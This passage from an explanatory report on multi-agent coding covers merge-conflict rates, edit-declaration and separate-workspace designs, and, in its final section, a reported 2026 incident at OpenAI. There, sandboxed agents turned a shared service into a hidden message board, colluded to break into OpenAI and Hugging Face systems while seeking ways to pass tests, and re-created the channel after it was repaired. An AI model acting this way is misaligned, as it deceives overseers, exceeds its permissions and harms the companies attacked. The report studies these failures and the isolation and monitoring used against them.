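At the lower rate, about nine of the 45 pairs in a project with ten open pull requests would conflict.

The gap between the rows is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that mixing agents causes conflicts. Developers might give two different products the same task to compare them, but would usually give several copies of one product different tasks. Pairs from different agents also occurred in only 122 of the 2,807 repositories.

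Most conflicts were in source code, and 58% were clashing edits to the same file. In another 27%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Assigning every existing file to one agent would prevent the first two kinds of conflict, but a designer would also need a rule about who may create new files.

The rate for pairs from the same agent is close to the 16% that Brun and colleagues found for human developers. This is weak evidence that agents and people conflict equally often, because Brun and colleagues counted merges that developers made, while Xu and colleagues merged pairs of changes that might never have ended up in the same program. Neither study of AI-written changes looked for semantic conflicts, so the total rate of incompatible changes must be higher.

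### Declaring edits in advance

A designer could reduce these conflicts by having agents declare what they intend to change before they start. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system that does this. Each agent lists the parts of the code it will change and those it might need to change. If two agents' lists overlap, the system makes the agents take turns.

The system's strict version reserves everything on the list from the start. The flexible version reserves only the definite changes, and checks for overlap again when an agent first needs to make one of the possible changes. It stops an agent that tries to make an undeclared change.

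Nikolaev first tested the system on six pairs of features from CooperBench. The strict version got both features working in all six pairs, compared with two for agents working in parallel without restrictions, but it did so by making the agents take turns every time. A simpler arrangement in which agents always took turns succeeded on four pairs. The strict version and this simpler arrangement are almost the same in practice, so the difference between six and four shows how much chance can affect such a small test.

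Nikolaev's follow-up study, also titled *Claim Plane* (2026), used 30 pairs, half of which CooperBench had labelled as conflicting. Each arrangement attempted every pair three times:

| Arrangement | Both features worked | Changes fitted together | Runs in which agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no restrictions | 23.3% | 65.6% | 0% |
| Strict declarations | 50.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
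| Flexible declarations | 22.2% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 95.6% | 100% |

Strict declarations more than doubled the success rate, but did no better than having the agents always take turns. The gain came entirely from the conflicting pairs, where success rose from 7% to 60%. Success on the other pairs stayed at 40%, although the system made the agents take turns in 93% of those runs too. Preparing the declarations also made the system almost four times as expensive as taking turns and, by Nikolaev's estimate, slightly slower. The study is therefore good evidence for taking turns on conflicting features, but not for declarations.

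The size of the gain is uncertain. The estimate is 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.6 to 60, and the 30 pairs came from only seven tasks.

The flexible version was better at predicting which pairs would conflict. It made agents take turns on 67% of the conflicting pairs and only 13% of the others. But it stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to make an undeclared change. In 45 of those runs, the declaration listed the right file but not the right lines. Fifteen of the changes were within ten lines of a declared region, and most of the rest were further away.

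In these failures, strict enforcement kept agents within their boundaries but made the joint task fail, because nobody could predict exactly where the work would lead. Reserving whole files would have allowed almost all of the blocked changes, but agents would have had to take turns more often. Nikolaev instead proposes letting agents ask to extend their declarations while they work.

### Separate files and separate workspaces

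Designers can also tell agents to keep to different files without enforcing the separation. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether such instructions are enough. In their system, a manager agent identifies the dependencies between parts of a project and divides the work among several engineer agents. An engineer can start a part only after the team has merged everything that part depends on. When an engineer finishes, it runs the relevant tests, submits its work, and resolves any conflicts with the main code itself.

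Geng and Neubig compared two versions of the team with a single agent. In one version, the engineers had different files but shared a workspace. In the other, each engineer also had its own copy of the code. The tasks were to write Python libraries from an outline and to reproduce research papers in code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores out of 100 were:

| Arrangement | Python libraries | Research papers |
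|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Team with different files, shared workspace | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Team with different files and separate workspaces | 59.1 | 63.3 |

Telling engineers to use different files helped slightly on the libraries, where the outline already showed which files existed and how they depended on each other. It didn't help on the research papers, where the manager had to invent the structure. Adding separate workspaces improved both scores. Separate workspaces alone can't prevent semantic conflicts, but here the engineers built on work the team had already merged and tested.

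This is one of the closest comparisons available between asking agents to stay apart and making them do so. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the files, because no team had separate workspaces but with overlapping assignments. Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise.

The team with separate workspaces cost over four times as much as the single agent on the libraries and took more than twice as long. A larger budget alone probably doesn't explain the team's higher score, since doubling the single agent's step limit barely helped and sometimes lowered its score. The team did better on the libraries with four engineers than with two, but worse with eight, when it spent more effort combining closely related changes.

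The manager's choices mattered at least as much as the number of engineers. In two runs on a machine-learning library called minitorch, the same kind of team passed 8.7% of the tests in one and 34.3% in the other. In the worse run, each engineer had its own work, but the manager never assigned a file that many other parts depended on. Across eight libraries, having the manager review every round of work raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2% but increased the running time by almost two thirds.

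### Agents that found each other

Unlike the agents in the projects above, the agents in a 2026 incident at OpenAI were supposed to work alone, but they started to cooperate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in July. Each agent had its own task and its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the sandboxes could all access one internal service for installing software, and agents began leaving notes for each other there.

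*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a service as an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents shared discoveries, asked for help and divided up the work. Together they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for ways to pass their tests, and nobody had told them to attack either company.

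These agents worked together even though they had separate objectives. Many were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to ask for help, and some of the agents that replied gave up their own tasks to work for the group. OpenAI believes the agents communicated partly because it had trained them to work in teams.

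The agents sometimes interfered with each other's work. One complained that others were delaying it and had ignored requests to pause. But, as in the pricing game, most of the harm came from cooperation. Anderson describes the incident as collusion between agents in a setting meant to keep them independent. Anderson also notes that copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories.

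The incident is consistent with the claim that agents are safe when they share neither objectives nor resources, because these agents shared the software service. But it shows how easily a designer can overlook a shared resource. Nobody had intended the service for communication between agents, and it wouldn't have appeared on a list of the files or tasks assigned to each one. OpenAI repaired the service in early July, which cleared the notes, but agents soon found another way to use it as a message board.

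It is less clear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. One agent doubted that it had permission to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others read the board and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson points out that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the board, so many that joined may already have been willing to misbehave.

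Checking each agent's assignment separately would also miss harmless-looking tasks that combine to cause harm. OpenAI has since made its sandboxes more isolated and now requires monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning during tests with tools. It had such a monitoring system before the incident but hadn't applied it to these tests. It later ran the current version on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
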